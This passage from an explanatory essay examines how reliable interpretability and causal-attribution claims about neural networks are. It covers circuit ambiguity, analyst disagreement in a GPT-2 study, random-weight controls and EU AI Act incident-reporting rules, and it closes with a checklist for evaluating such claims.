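In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to check a very large number of explanations. They trained the networks on simple logical rules such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. It could also check for the first input without the second, and for the second without the first, and output true if it finds either.

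In one network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, 85 different circuits (subsets of the neurons and connections, run without the rest) reproduced the rule perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons computed.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms. For each one, they searched the network for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithm's intermediate steps, even after swapping in values from a different input. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, with 159 ways in total to match them to the network.

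The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 in networks with five, and no network had only one. Training the same network on several rules at once reduced the number but didn't remove the ambiguity. These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large models might behave differently. They argue that anyone who thinks so should explain why the ambiguity would disappear.

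Choosing the smallest circuit that reproduces an output doesn't always identify a single explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, into two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. Three circuits reproduce the output when everything else is set to zero: A alone, B alone, and both together. A and B are equally small, and nothing about the network makes one a better explanation than the other.

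A mixed arm, which keeps the input at 0 but sets A to 1, can separate the explanations. The real network outputs 1, while the explanation that uses only B predicts 0, so that explanation is wrong. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that uses only A, which leaves only the circuit with both parts. This matches Case B, where either component is enough. An investigator who tested only whether a circuit could work alone would have named A or B arbitrarily. According to the paper, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates in a large network.

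### Two analysts, one model

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much the analyst's choices matter in a small but real language model. The paper's context is the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". If a company used a circuit as evidence, a second analyst with the same model and tool should be able to reach a compatible conclusion.

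Mahale used GPT-2 small and the familiar task of naming the person who receives something. The analysis varied seven choices:

- the formula that scores each connection
- the way of removing a connection
- the baseline prompts
- the measure of success
- the threshold for keeping a connection
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed that selects them

Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance. A program then turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the behaviour came mainly from early, middle or late layers and whether it involved few or many components.

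Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. These are the chances that two of them led to different statements:

| What the analysts agree on beforehand | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The measure of success | 59.4% |
| The size of the circuit, which the statement then leaves out | 27.1% |

The most common statement, from 41.1% of the circuits, attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers. The next most common, from 28.5%, attributed it to a few components, mainly in late layers. Mahale proposes that a company should file such a statement only if a large majority of defensible analyses support it, and even the loosest version of this rule requires 80%.

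The circuits didn't seem to be different descriptions of one mechanism. The median pair shared only 4% of their combined connections. Two circuits often solved a similar proportion of the examples, but the sets of examples they solved matched barely more than expected by chance. The circuits were still better than random selections. Among circuits of equal size, statements conflicted in 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits.

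The study covers one old model and one task, and more than half of the combinations produced no circuit. It also weights the rest equally, while real analysts may mostly use a few standard settings. The 73.2% therefore isn't an estimate of how often two auditors would disagree.

Searching for a circuit leaves many choices to the analyst, whereas two people who patch the same named head, with the same prompts and the same measure, should get almost exactly the same number. A claim that describes an operation and its result, such as "giving this head its baseline value lowered the rate from 30% to 10%", is easier to replicate than a claim about where in the network a behaviour comes from.

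### Testing a method where there is nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond. The researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

The same thing can happen in a language model. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If none of them has any effect and an investigator tests each at the usual 5% level, about seven will appear significant.

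*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the whole analysis on systems that don't contain the mechanism in question, for example copies of the network with random weights. If k of B such copies score at least as well as the real model, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 20 random copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%. The paper applies this test to probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. Probes on BERT, an older language model, distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance at every layer. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The words of a review contain a lot of information about its tone, and random layers preserve much of it.

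A model with random weights would be too easy a comparison for most claims about harmful output, because it can't write dangerous advice. The paper calls passing this test a low bar and suggests more specific alternatives. In the chest-pain case, an investigator could compare the suspected heads with randomly chosen groups of the same size. They could also patch between two neutral lines, where the method should find nothing that explains dangerous advice. For a claim about data, they could run the attribution method on a model that never trained on the bad batch, since a method such as RepT may select examples for how they look.

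### True explanations and useful ones

Some researchers doubt that an explanation has to be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if people can use it to predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues mention the dispute about patches that work through normally dormant pathways, in which Wu and colleagues defended their method partly on pragmatic grounds. Classical mechanics also has different formulations that make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient.

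Realists hold that the network carries out one particular computation, and that an explanation should describe it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic side but argues that realists still need evidence that rules out other candidate algorithms. Pragmatists need evidence too, because a method can look useful on a benchmark yet do no better than a random control.

How much it matters whether an attribution is the only valid explanation depends on how it will be used. A company choosing a repair can accept several explanations, provided that the repair works on new questions and doesn't cause harm elsewhere. But an incomplete explanation can be unfair when it is used to assign blame. If components A and B come from different suppliers and each is enough to produce a dangerous answer, a report that names only A is unfair to A's supplier, even if every number in it is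 correct.

### What European rules ask for

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents once they have established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. They usually have up to 15 days after learning of the incident, though they can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, calls for a root-cause analysis of serious incidents involving models that pose systemic risks. The analysis covers the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. A 2026 regulation amended the Act, so providers need to check the current wording and dates.

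The causal link in the Act is between the whole system and the harm. To assess it in the chest-pain case, someone would have to find out whether the user followed the advice and what they would have done without an assistant. Splitting the model into components does not show either of these, but it becomes relevant when the provider has to explain why the system gave that answer and how to prevent similar ones.

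Prompt swaps and patched runs can take only hours, so a provider could include their results in a first report. Results from training several models with and without the batch may have to wait for the complete report. The code's request for contributing factors suits the method better than a request for one root cause would. In Case A, for example, the provider could list both the batch and the line.

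The Act also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system", as Mahale quotes it. A circuit diagram is unlikely to give them such an explanation. A rerun with one fact about the person changed would be easier to understand, but the company can do this only if it kept the model version that made the decision.

### Questions to ask about a claim

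1. What are the two conditions being compared, and what took the component's place when someone removed it?
2. Could the person making the claim change that component, or did they only observe it?
3. Did changing it leave the other components alone, and do the pieces together reproduce the original system?
4. Did anyone run the mixed arms? If a judge, a gradient or a log supplied the answer instead, how often has that method agreed with real reruns?
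5. Was the tested system the one that produced the output, with the same model version, system prompt, tools and filter?
6. How closely did an unedited replay match the original run?
7. Is the claim about a rate or about one answer?
8. Does "caused" mean necessary, sufficient or a share, and what happened when the other suspects changed too?
9. If the claim is about training data, how many training runs support it?
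10. How many components, prompts and measures did the investigator try, and would other reasonable choices have led to the same component?
11. What did the method find in a case where there was nothing to find?
12. If the claim led to a repair, did the repair work on questions that the investigator hadn't used to find it?
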